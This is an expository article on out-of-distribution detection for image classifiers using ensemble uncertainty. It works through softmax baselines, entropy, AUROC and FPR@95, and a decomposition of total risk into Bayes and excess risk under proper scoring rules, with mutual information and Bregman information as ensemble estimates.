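# Out-of-distribution detection from ensemble uncertainty: excess risk, total risk and mutual information as scores

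## Flagging unfamiliar images with an ensemble

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a different distribution than its training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Image classifiers need OOD detection because they have a fixed list of classes and assign one of them to every image, whatever it shows. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. It should reject the picture, but a plain classifier will label it as some dish. The same failure could be dangerous in a self-driving car, so they want the system to warn the driver and hand over control when a scene is unlike anything in its training data.

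One widely used way to detect unfamiliar images is to train several networks on the same data and combine their predictions for each image into a single uncertainty score. Researchers use several such scores because uncertainty can be split into parts, and they disagree about which part indicates that an image is unfamiliar.

### A score and a threshold

A neural network that classifies images into $K$ classes ends in $K$ real numbers, the logits $v_1, \dots, v_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

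$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{v_j}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. If the first logit rises to 4, the probability rises to 0.98. The probabilities always sum to 1 over the known classes, so softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these". *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) gives the example of a pigeon shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, which still splits its probability between cat and dog.

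A detector therefore adds a second decision to the classification. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define this decision using an uncertainty score $U(x)$ for each image $x$ and a threshold $t$. An image counts as OOD if $U(x) \ge t$; otherwise it counts as ID and keeps its predicted class. Lowering $t$ catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones. Scores that need only the classifier's own output are attractive partly because whoever sets $t$ normally has no sample of the OOD images that will turn up later.

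The simplest such score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used the largest softmax probability as a measure of confidence, so $U(x)$ is its negative. This probability is unreliable at face value: when they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the predicted class had an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small changes in the logits into large changes in the probabilities. Familiar images still tended to get higher maxima, and detection with a threshold depends only on that difference in ranking. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the pair with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their score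 as still hard to beat.

### From one network to several

A single network outputs one probability vector per image. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks and combining their outputs. All $M$ members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture and train on the whole training set, but each starts from its own random weights and receives the data in its own random order. They recommended five members by default. In their experiments, the older practice of giving each member a random resample of the data made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images, and deep networks typically do better with more data. Random starts and shuffling were enough to make the members differ, because training a neural network can end in many different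 solutions.

The average of the members' class probabilities is the mean prediction, $\bar p$. If member $m$ gives class $k$ a probability of $p_{mk}$, the mean prediction gives that class

$$\bar p_k = \frac{p_{1k} + p_{2k} + \dots + p_{Mk}}{M}$$

The mean prediction is also called the posterior predictive distribution. The name comes from a Bayesian interpretation, which treats the ensemble members as samples from a distribution over the weights that are plausible given the training data. Xia and Bouganis adopt this interpretation because it gives convenient formulas, and say they are not much concerned with how accurate it is.

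Other methods also yield several predictions per image. Many networks randomly switch off units during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues this at test time and runs the same image through the network repeatedly. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of a trained network's loss to fit a Gaussian distribution around its weights, from which further sets of weights can be drawn. Both methods take less computation than training five networks. In the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty quality, though among the methods that take the most computation to run. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that a deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network at telling ImageNet photographs from textures and from nature pictures.

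### Entropy, divergence and disagreement

To turn a probability vector into one number, most of these methods use Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, 0.33 for the prediction (0.9, 0.1), and 0.69, its maximum, for (0.5, 0.5). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the entropy of the mean prediction in an early test on unfamiliar images. They trained networks on MNIST digits and then showed them letters of the alphabet. As they added networks to the ensemble, the entropy on the letters rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout. With dropout, some letters had an entropy near zero, so the network confidently classified them as digits.

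Comparing two predictions takes a second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions is 0 when they are the same and grows as they move apart. It depends on the order of the predictions. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51.

The divergence can distinguish images with the same mean prediction. Suppose an ensemble has two members. For one image, both output (0.5, 0.5). For another image, one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). The mean prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both images, with an entropy of 0.69, but each member's divergence from the mean is 0 for the first image and 0.37 for the second. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summed these divergences over the members to measure disagreement.

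The two images illustrate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which runs through the whole literature. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to ambiguity in the data. As Hofman and colleagues put it, even someone who knew the true class probabilities could not predict the label with certainty. For example, if a thumbnail is too coarse to tell a cat from a dog, collecting more thumbnails will not help. Epistemic uncertainty is due to the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data can in principle reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the boundary is a modelling convention rather than a fixed property of the data, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the choice of models and features. With a sharper camera, for instance, the cat and the dog might be easy to tell apart.

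Disagreement between ensemble members is an appealing score because an image of an unknown class looks like the plainest case of missing knowledge. Every member had to fit the same labels near the training images, so the members should agree there. Further away there was no such constraint, and networks that started from different weights should diverge. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw something like this when they tested on letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which resembles a handwritten 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit. But this was a qualitative observation on small grey images, and Xia and Bouganis dispute that the pattern carries over to ImageNet.

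Unfamiliar images are presumed to have high epistemic uncertainty, so OOD detection commonly serves as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, according to Hofman and colleagues. A poor result is then hard to interpret, because the score may be flawed or unfamiliar images may not have high epistemic uncertainty as the score defines it.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a 2024 analysis of benchmarks, separates two ways test images can differ from the training data. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but other features of the images change, as when a system trained on daytime scenes runs at night. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, such as bicycles in images given to a system with no bicycle class. Image benchmarks for OOD detection mostly target semantic shift, but a test set from a different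 source usually also introduces some covariate shift.

Four datasets account for most of the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in 10 classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same number of images, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN consists of colour images, also 32 by 32 pixels, of digits from house numbers.
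- ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution. Some studies use a subset of 200 classes.

Experimenters train on one dataset and use another as the unfamiliar images, after removing any overlap. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of standard tests, removed 1,207 images from a reduced version of ImageNet because they showed CIFAR-10 classes. It also divided the OOD sets into near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets, which also have an obviously different style.

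Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept a similar division for CIFAR-10 in *OpenOOD v1.5*, with CIFAR-100 as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes are too varied for this kind of judgement, they sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so the near-OOD sets are harder by definition.

The terms "soft" and "hard" need some care. Zhang and colleagues use "hard-OOD" as another name for near-OOD, and mean by it that detection is difficult. Kotelevskii and Panov mean something else. Their soft-OOD images are altered pictures to which the training labels still apply, such as blurred photographs of the training classes. Their hard-OOD images belong to none of the training classes, so there is no good way to define correct probabilities over those classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 the two vocabularies line up as follows:

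| Test images | What differs | Zhang and colleagues | Kotelevskii and Panov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred CIFAR-10 | Image quality | Still ID, with covariate shift | Soft-OOD |
| CIFAR-100 | Classes | Near-OOD, or "hard" | Hard-OOD |
| SVHN | Classes and style | Far-OOD, or "easy" | Hard-OOD |

The first row matters most for comparing results. Zhang and colleagues hold that a classifier should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Their "full-spectrum" tests treat altered pictures of known classes as in-distribution, so flagging one is an error. Kotelevskii and Panov instead count flagging a blurred picture as a success in their experiments.

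### AUROC and FPR@95

Every threshold trades missed OOD images against rejected ID images, so researchers usually compare scores over all thresholds. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the area is also the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID image. A score that ranks images at random has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

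Suppose three ID images have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images have scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD images at 0.3 and 0.5 each score higher than two of the ID images, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all three. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of one OOD and one ID image, which gives an AUROC of about 78%.

On this scale, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline scored 95% at separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of scenes, 91% at separating CIFAR-100 from the same scenes, and 85% at separating MNIST digits from typeface characters. They also caution that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. If only one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector can have a high AUROC and most of its alarms can still be false.

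FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the single threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) cut this rate from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 by rescaling the softmax and slightly perturbing each image.

The meaning of FPR@95 depends on which images count as positive, and papers differ on this. If ID images are positive, the threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD images it also accepts. Yang, Wang and colleagues use this definition in *OpenOOD*, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does too. If OOD images are positive, the threshold flags 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of ID images it wrongly flags. Zhang and colleagues switched to this definition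 in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change FPR@95 a lot. In the six-score example above, each side has only three images, so 95% has to mean all three. Accepting every ID image requires a threshold just above 0.6, which also accepts two of the three OOD images, for an FPR@95 of 67%. Catching every OOD image requires a threshold at 0.3 or just below, which wrongly flags one of the three ID images, for an FPR@95 of 33%.

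## Total risk, Bayes risk and excess risk

Entropy, the largest softmax probability and the divergence between ensemble members came into use at different times and for different reasons. Kotelevskii and Panov object that the field has no strict definition of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, so it is unclear whether two measures complement or contradict each other. Their framework, published as *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2025), derives the measures from one quantity, a model's expected loss on a single image.

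### The expected loss at one image

Let $\eta = (\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K)$ be the true class probabilities for an image $x$. If 70% of the animals that could produce a certain coarse thumbnail are cats and 30% are dogs, then $\eta = (0.7, 0.3)$. Let $p$ be the model's predicted probabilities for $x$. A loss function $\ell(p, k)$ measures how bad the prediction $p$ is when the label is class $k$. Classifiers are usually trained with $-\log p_k$, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability.

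The pointwise risk is the average of this loss over the labels the image could have, weighted by their true probabilities:

$$R(p \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \ell(p, k)$$

It is also called the total risk. Even a model that predicted $\eta$ exactly would have some expected loss, because the label would still be random. That loss is the Bayes risk, $R(\eta \mid x)$. Subtracting it from the total risk leaves the excess risk:

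$$\underbrace{R(p \mid x)}_{\text{total risk}} = \underbrace{R(\eta \mid x)}_{\text{Bayes risk}} + \underbrace{R(p \mid x) - R(\eta \mid x)}_{\text{excess risk}}$$

This equation holds for any loss, and it is useful because its two terms depend on different quantities. The Bayes risk depends on $\eta$ and the loss function but not on $p$. A larger network or a million more thumbnails would not change it, so it serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk would be zero if the model predicted the true probabilities $\eta$, so it serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

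Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, give two reasons why a model can fall short of $\eta$. There is model uncertainty if no model in the family can represent the true probabilities, and approximation uncertainty if training had too little data or computation to find the best model in the family. A better choice of family reduces model uncertainty, and more data reduces approximation uncertainty, so both count as epistemic.

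Their distinction also shows that excess risk differs from disagreement between models. Models that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. Excess risk includes this shared error because it is measured against the truth, whereas disagreement is measured only between the models. Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. They fitted it to points at the two ends of an interval, and in the gap between them its error band failed badly to contain the true curve.

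### Proper scoring rules

The excess risk makes sense as a measure of ignorance only if no prediction has a lower expected loss than $\eta$. Some natural-looking losses violate this condition, such as the linear loss, $\ell(p, k) = 1 - p_k$. For the thumbnail with $\eta = (0.7, 0.3)$, a model that predicts (0.7, 0.3) has an expected linear loss of 0.42, but an overconfident model that predicts (1, 0) has an expected loss of 0.3, which gives it an excess risk of −0.12.

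A scoring rule is a loss on predicted probabilities, and the proper ones exclude this outcome. A rule is proper if, for every $\eta$ and every $p$,

$$\sum_k \eta_k\, \ell(\eta, k) \le \sum_k \eta_k\, \ell(p, k)$$

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = \eta$. To minimize her expected loss under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster therefore has to report exactly what she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the linear score is improper for forecasts of continuous quantities too, where it encourages forecasters to assign too much probability to the most likely values.

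They treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their formulas have the opposite sign to those here. Most of the recent literature treats scores as losses to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The same review reports that proper scoring rules became a standard way to assess probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

All proper scoring rules have a common form. McCarthy found it in 1956 for forecasts with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. Apart from a technical condition on infinite losses, a rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function $G$ such that

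$$\ell(p, k) = \langle G'(p), p\rangle - G'_k(p) - G(p)$$

It is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, and strictly convex if the line is above the graph everywhere except at its ends. $\langle a, b\rangle$ is the sum of the products $a_j b_j$, and $G'(p)$ is the gradient of $G$ at $p$. Where the graph has a corner, $G'(p)$ can be any slope for which the tangent stays on or below the graph.

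The log score comes from $G(p) = \sum_j p_j \log p_j$, the negative Shannon entropy. The $k$-th component of its gradient is $1 + \log p_k$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, $\langle G'(p), p\rangle$ equals $1 + \sum_j p_j \log p_j$. Substituting these into the formula leaves only $-\log p_k$, the usual training loss.

### Deriving the three risks

With this form, Kotelevskii and Panov derive the three risks for all proper scoring rules at once. The total risk is the average of $\ell(p, k)$ over the true probabilities. Only the term $G'_k(p)$ depends on the label, so the average is

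$$R_{\text{total}} = \langle G'(p), p\rangle - G(p) - \langle G'(p), \eta\rangle$$

For a fixed prediction, the total risk is linear in $\eta$, so averaging it over several candidates for the true probabilities gives the same result as computing it once for their average.

The Bayes risk follows by setting $p = \eta$. The two scalar products cancel, leaving

$$R_{\text{Bayes}} = -G(\eta)$$

For the log score, the Bayes risk is the entropy of the true probabilities. Because $G$ is convex, $-G$ is concave, and with two classes the graph of the entropy is an arch.

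Subtracting the Bayes risk from the total risk gives the excess risk:

$$R_{\text{excess}} = G(\eta) - G(p) - \langle G'(p), \eta - p\rangle = D_G(\eta \parallel p)$$

This expression is the Bregman divergence from the truth $\eta$ to the prediction $p$. It is the vertical gap at $\eta$ between the graph of $G$ and its tangent at $p$. The tangent approximates $G$ well near $p$ and less well further away.

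A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the gap cannot be negative. Every rule of this form is therefore proper, meaning that no prediction can have a lower expected loss than the true distribution. If $G$ is strictly convex, the tangent touches the graph only at $p$, so the excess risk is zero only when the prediction equals the true distribution.

Swapping the truth and the prediction can change a Bregman divergence, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the Bregman divergence for the log score, can change when its arguments are swapped.

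### The log, Brier and zero-one scores

Three scoring rules are common in work on ensembles. The log score is the usual training loss. The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The zero-one score is 0 if the class with the highest predicted probability, written $\hat k$ in the table, is correct and 1 otherwise.

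| | Log score | Brier score | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the label is $k$ | $-\log p_k$ | $\sum_j p_j^2 - 2p_k + 1$ | 0 if $k = \hat k$, otherwise 1 |
| $G(\eta)$ | $\sum_k \eta_k \log \eta_k$ | $\sum_k \eta_k^2 - 1$ | $\max_k \eta_k - 1$ |
| Total risk | $-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k$ | $\sum_k (\eta_k - p_k)^2 + 1 - \sum_k \eta_k^2$ | $1 - \eta_{\hat k}$ |
| Bayes risk (aleatoric) | $-\sum_k \eta_k \log \eta_k$ | $1 - \sum_k \eta_k^2$ | $1 - \max_k \eta_k$ |
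| Excess risk (epistemic) | $\sum_k \eta_k \log (\eta_k / p_k)$ | $\sum_k (\eta_k - p_k)^2$ | $\max_k \eta_k - \eta_{\hat k}$ |

Under the log score, the total risk is the cross-entropy, the Bayes risk is the Shannon entropy and the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Bayes risk of the Brier score is the Gini impurity, which Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, explain as the probability of guessing the label wrong when the guess is drawn at random from the true probabilities. Under the zero-one score, the total risk is the probability that the predicted class is wrong. The Bayes risk of the zero-one score, with the model's own prediction in place of $\eta$, ranks images exactly as Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline does.

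Kotelevskii and Panov also derive the same three risks for the spherical score and a "negative log" score. The excess risk of the spherical score depends on the angle between the vectors $\eta$ and $p$. The excess risk of the negative log score is the Itakura–Saito distance, a divergence based on the ratios $\eta_k / p_k$.

The choice of scoring rule can affect which images look most uncertain, and therefore which ones a detector flags. With two classes, the Bayes risks of the log, Brier and zero-one scores always rank images in the same order, because each of them rises as the larger probability falls towards 0.5. With three classes, the orders can differ. Suppose one image has true probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a second has (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The zero-one Bayes risk is higher for the first image, at 0.5 against 0.4. The entropy, which is the Bayes risk of the log score, is higher for the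 second, at 0.95 against 0.69, because its probability is spread over all three classes. The Brier Bayes risk is also higher for the second, at 0.56 against 0.5.

Gneiting and Raftery classify the zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper, although Kotelevskii and Panov list it among the strictly proper rules. The true probabilities minimize the expected zero-one loss, but so does every other prediction that gives the same class the highest probability. The corresponding $G$, $\max_k \eta_k - 1$, is piecewise linear, so it is convex but not strictly convex. For this reason Gneiting and Raftery do not count the score's excess risk as a Bregman divergence.

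### One prediction under three scores

Suppose the model is too confident about the coarse thumbnail: the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3), and it predicts (0.9, 0.1).

Under the log score, the loss is $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ if the animal is a cat and $-\log 0.1 = 2.303$ if it is a dog. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives a total risk of 0.765. The Bayes risk is the entropy of (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.611, so the excess risk is 0.154.

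The tangent to the entropy curve gives the same result. At a cat probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.325 and the curve's slope is −2.197. Moving back along the tangent to 0.7 adds 0.2 × 2.197, which gives a total risk of 0.765. The excess risk is the difference between this total risk and the entropy at 0.7, which is 0.611.

Under the Brier score, the loss is 0.02 for a cat and 1.62 for a dog, which gives a total risk of 0.50. The Bayes risk is $1 - 0.49 - 0.09 = 0.42$. The excess risk is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$, the sum of the squared errors in the two probabilities.

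Under the zero-one score, the model predicts "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. A model with the true probabilities would also predict "cat" and be wrong just as often. The total risk and the Bayes risk are both 0.3, so the excess risk is zero.

| Score | Total risk | Bayes risk | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| Brier | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Zero-one | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

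The zero-one excess risk is zero although the predicted probabilities are clearly wrong, because the zero-one loss depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability, and the model's overconfidence does not change that class. Similarly, Hofman and colleagues point out that the average of this measure over an ensemble can be zero while the members still differ in how confident they are about the top class and in how they spread the rest of the probability.

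Other predictions for the same thumbnail show how differently the scores treat particular errors. These are their excess risks when the truth is still (0.7, 0.3):

| Prediction | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.154 | 0.08 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.778 | 0.168 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.184 | 0.18 | 0.4 |

The log score gives (0.99, 0.01) by far the highest excess risk, since its loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The Brier loss is at most 2, and under this score (0.4, 0.6) has slightly higher excess risk than (0.99, 0.01). Under the zero-one score, only (0.4, 0.6) has any excess risk, because it is the only one of the four predictions that changes the answer to "dog".

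Exchanging the truth and the prediction can change the excess risk under the log and zero-one scores, but not under the Brier score. Under the log score, the excess risk is 0.154 when the truth is (0.7, 0.3) and the prediction is (0.9, 0.1), and 0.116 when the two are exchanged. Under the zero-one score, it is 0.4 when the truth is (0.7, 0.3) and the prediction is (0.4, 0.6), and 0.2 when the two are exchanged.

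### The true probabilities are unknown

These calculations assumed that $\eta$ was known, but for real images it almost never is. A training image typically has a single label, which is one draw from $\eta$, and a new image has no label. For an image that belongs to none of the classes, it is doubtful that $\eta$ exists. All three risks depend on $\eta$, so a model's output alone is not enough to compute any of them.

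In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) trace the use of pointwise risk as a measure of uncertainty to two earlier works. In DEUP, Lahlou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's errors on data outside its training set. They then subtract an estimate of the aleatoric part or, if they have none, treat the predicted error as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. In 2022, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues instead used Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, which estimates the class probabilities at an input from the labels of nearby training examples. The estimator's known large-sample behaviour let them approximate the excess risk.

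Kotelevskii and Panov consider such results hard to obtain for models in general, and use an ensemble's predictions in place of $\eta$.

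## Estimating the risks from an ensemble, and where mutual information comes in

The Bayesian interpretation treats each ensemble member $p_1, \dots, p_M$ as a plausible candidate for the true probabilities $\eta$. Kotelevskii and Panov derive several estimates of the risks by substituting the individual members or their mean at different places in the risk formulas. One of these estimates is mutual information (MI), a widely used measure of disagreement between the members.

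### Members or mean

The excess risk $D_G(\eta \parallel p)$ depends on the truth $\eta$ and the prediction $p$. Kotelevskii and Panov replace the truth in one of two ways. They either substitute each ensemble member's prediction for $\eta$ and average the $M$ resulting risks, or substitute the members' mean prediction $\bar p$. The prediction $p$ can be replaced in the same two ways.

The order of averaging matters whenever the risk is a curved function of its argument. If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average of their entropies is 0.325, while the entropy of their mean prediction, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.693.

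In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2025) similarly sort the entropy-based measures by both the model that makes the prediction and the approximation.

### Two estimates each of total and Bayes risk

Because the total risk is linear in $\eta$, only the choice of prediction makes a difference, which leaves two estimates:

$$T_{\text{members}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \Big( \langle G'(p_j), p_j\rangle - G(p_j) - \langle G'(p_j), \bar p\rangle \Big), \qquad T_{\text{mean}} = -G(\bar p)$$

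Under the log score, $T_{\text{members}}$ is the expected pairwise cross-entropy, which is the average log loss when one randomly chosen member predicts a label drawn from another's predictive distribution. $T_{\text{mean}}$ is the entropy of the mean prediction, also called the ensemble entropy.

The Bayes risk does not depend on the prediction, so it also has two estimates, one for each way of replacing the truth:

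$$B_{\text{members}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} G(p_i), \qquad B_{\text{mean}} = -G(\bar p)$$

Under the log score, $B_{\text{members}}$ is the mean of the members' own entropies, or average entropy, and $B_{\text{mean}}$ is again the ensemble entropy.

Ensemble entropy therefore estimates both total risk and Bayes risk. If $\bar p$ is both the truth and the prediction, the model makes no avoidable error, so its total risk equals its Bayes risk. "Total" and "aleatoric" in a results table can thus refer to the same number, and a reader has to check the formula behind each label.

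### Four estimates of excess risk

The excess risk depends on both arguments in a curved way, so all four combinations matter:

| Stand-in for the truth | Prediction | Estimate of excess risk | Name | Under the log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | Each member | $\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i\sum_j D_G(p_i \parallel p_j)$ | Expected pairwise Bregman divergence | Expected pairwise KL |
| Each member | Mean | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i D_G(p_i \parallel \bar p)$ | Bregman information | Mutual information (MI) |
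| Mean | Each member | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j D_G(\bar p \parallel p_j)$ | Reverse Bregman information | Reverse mutual information |
| Mean | Mean | $D_G(\bar p \parallel \bar p) = 0$ | None | None |

In the log-score case, Bregman information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the members to their mean:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \parallel \bar p)$$

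Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement with a sum of divergences that equals $M$ times MI, so both scores rank images in the same order. Many papers call MI "BALD", for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. In active learning, a model selects the examples that people should label next.

The names "forward" and "reverse" depend on the order of the arguments, which varies between papers. Hofman and colleagues put the prediction first, so their $D(\bar\theta, \theta)$ is the forward version in the table above.

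The pairwise estimate includes pairs that match a member with itself, each with a divergence of zero. Leaving them out multiplies the estimate by $M/(M-1)$. This factor is the same for every image, so it cannot change the AUROC, but the sums derived below no longer hold with it.

### Bregman information is a Jensen gap

Banerjee and colleagues defined Bregman information in 2005 as the expected Bregman divergence of a random quantity from its own mean. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) explains that it generalises the variance. If $G(x) = x^2$ for a single number $x$, the Bregman divergence is the squared difference, so the Bregman information is the variance.

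Hofman and colleagues give a short proof of a second formula. Writing out the divergence of each member from the mean and averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i D_G(p_i \parallel \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i G(p_i) - G(\bar p) - \Big\langle G'(\bar p),\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)\Big\rangle$$

The members' deviations from their own mean add up to zero, so the last term disappears:

$$\text{Bregman information} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i G(p_i) - G(\bar p)$$

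By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Bregman information is the gap between the two. If $G$ is strictly convex, as it is for the log and Brier scores, the gap is zero only when all members make the same prediction.

For the log score, $-G$ is the entropy, and rearranging the formula gives the best-known identity in this literature:

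$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{MI}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Hofman and colleagues interpret the gap as the value of knowing which member is right. A forecaster who does not know this predicts $\bar p$. If someone tells her, she can switch to the right member, and her expected loss falls by exactly the Bregman information. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) takes a similar view but uses "Bayes risk" differently, to mean the sum of a fundamental limit and the minimum excess risk, so it already includes epistemic uncertainty.

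Under the zero-one score, the Bregman information can be zero even when the members differ. For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), their highest probabilities average 0.75, which is also the highest probability of their mean prediction. The Bregman information is therefore zero, although MI is 0.063.

Spreading the members further apart around the same mean cannot lower Bregman information, as Hofman and colleagues also note. This guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between images with different means. The members (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) differ by 0.2 in the probability of the first class, and so do (0.99, 0.01) and (0.79, 0.21). Brier Bregman information is 0.02 for both pairs, but MI, which uses the log score, is 0.020 for the first pair and 0.062 for the second. The same difference in probability gives a higher MI when the members are confident, because the entropy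 curve bends more sharply near its ends.

MI also has an upper limit of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of ensemble members. The mean prediction gives each class at least $1/M$ of the probability that any one member gives it, so the ratio $p_{ik}/\bar p_k$ inside the divergence is at most $M$. For five members the limit is 1.61, even on ImageNet, where the entropy of a prediction over the thousand classes can reach 6.91. Reverse MI and expected pairwise KL, by contrast, can grow without bound if one member gives almost no probability to a class that another gives high probability.

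### How the estimates add up

The pairwise divergence is the sum of Bregman information and reverse Bregman information. To prove this, hold one prediction $q$ fixed and let the members stand in for the truth:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i D_G(p_i \parallel q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i G(p_i) - G(q) - \langle G'(q), \bar p - q\rangle$$

Adding and subtracting $G(\bar p)$ splits the right-hand side into two familiar pieces:

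$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i D_G(p_i \parallel q) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i G(p_i) - G(\bar p)}_{\text{Bregman information}} + \underbrace{G(\bar p) - G(q) - \langle G'(q), \bar p - q\rangle}_{D_G(\bar p \parallel q)}$$

For squared distance, this is the fact that the average squared distance from a point to a cloud of points equals the cloud's variance plus the squared distance to its centre. Setting $q$ to each member in turn and averaging once more turns the last term into reverse Bregman information:

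$$\text{pairwise divergence} = \text{Bregman information} + \text{reverse Bregman information}$$

Kotelevskii and Panov take this step from an unpublished 2013 manuscript by David Pfau on bias and variance. Researchers studying bias and variance look for similar splits of a model's expected loss. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, reports that clean splits exist for Bregman divergences, including cross-entropy. For losses such as the zero-one loss, the proposed splits either do not sum to the expected loss or define bias and variance in ways that lack essential properties.

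The four estimates of excess risk are also the four possible differences between an estimate of total risk and an estimate of Bayes risk:

| | Minus $B_{\text{members}}$ | Minus $B_{\text{mean}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T_{\text{members}}$ | Pairwise divergence | Reverse Bregman information |
| $T_{\text{mean}}$ | Bregman information | 0 |

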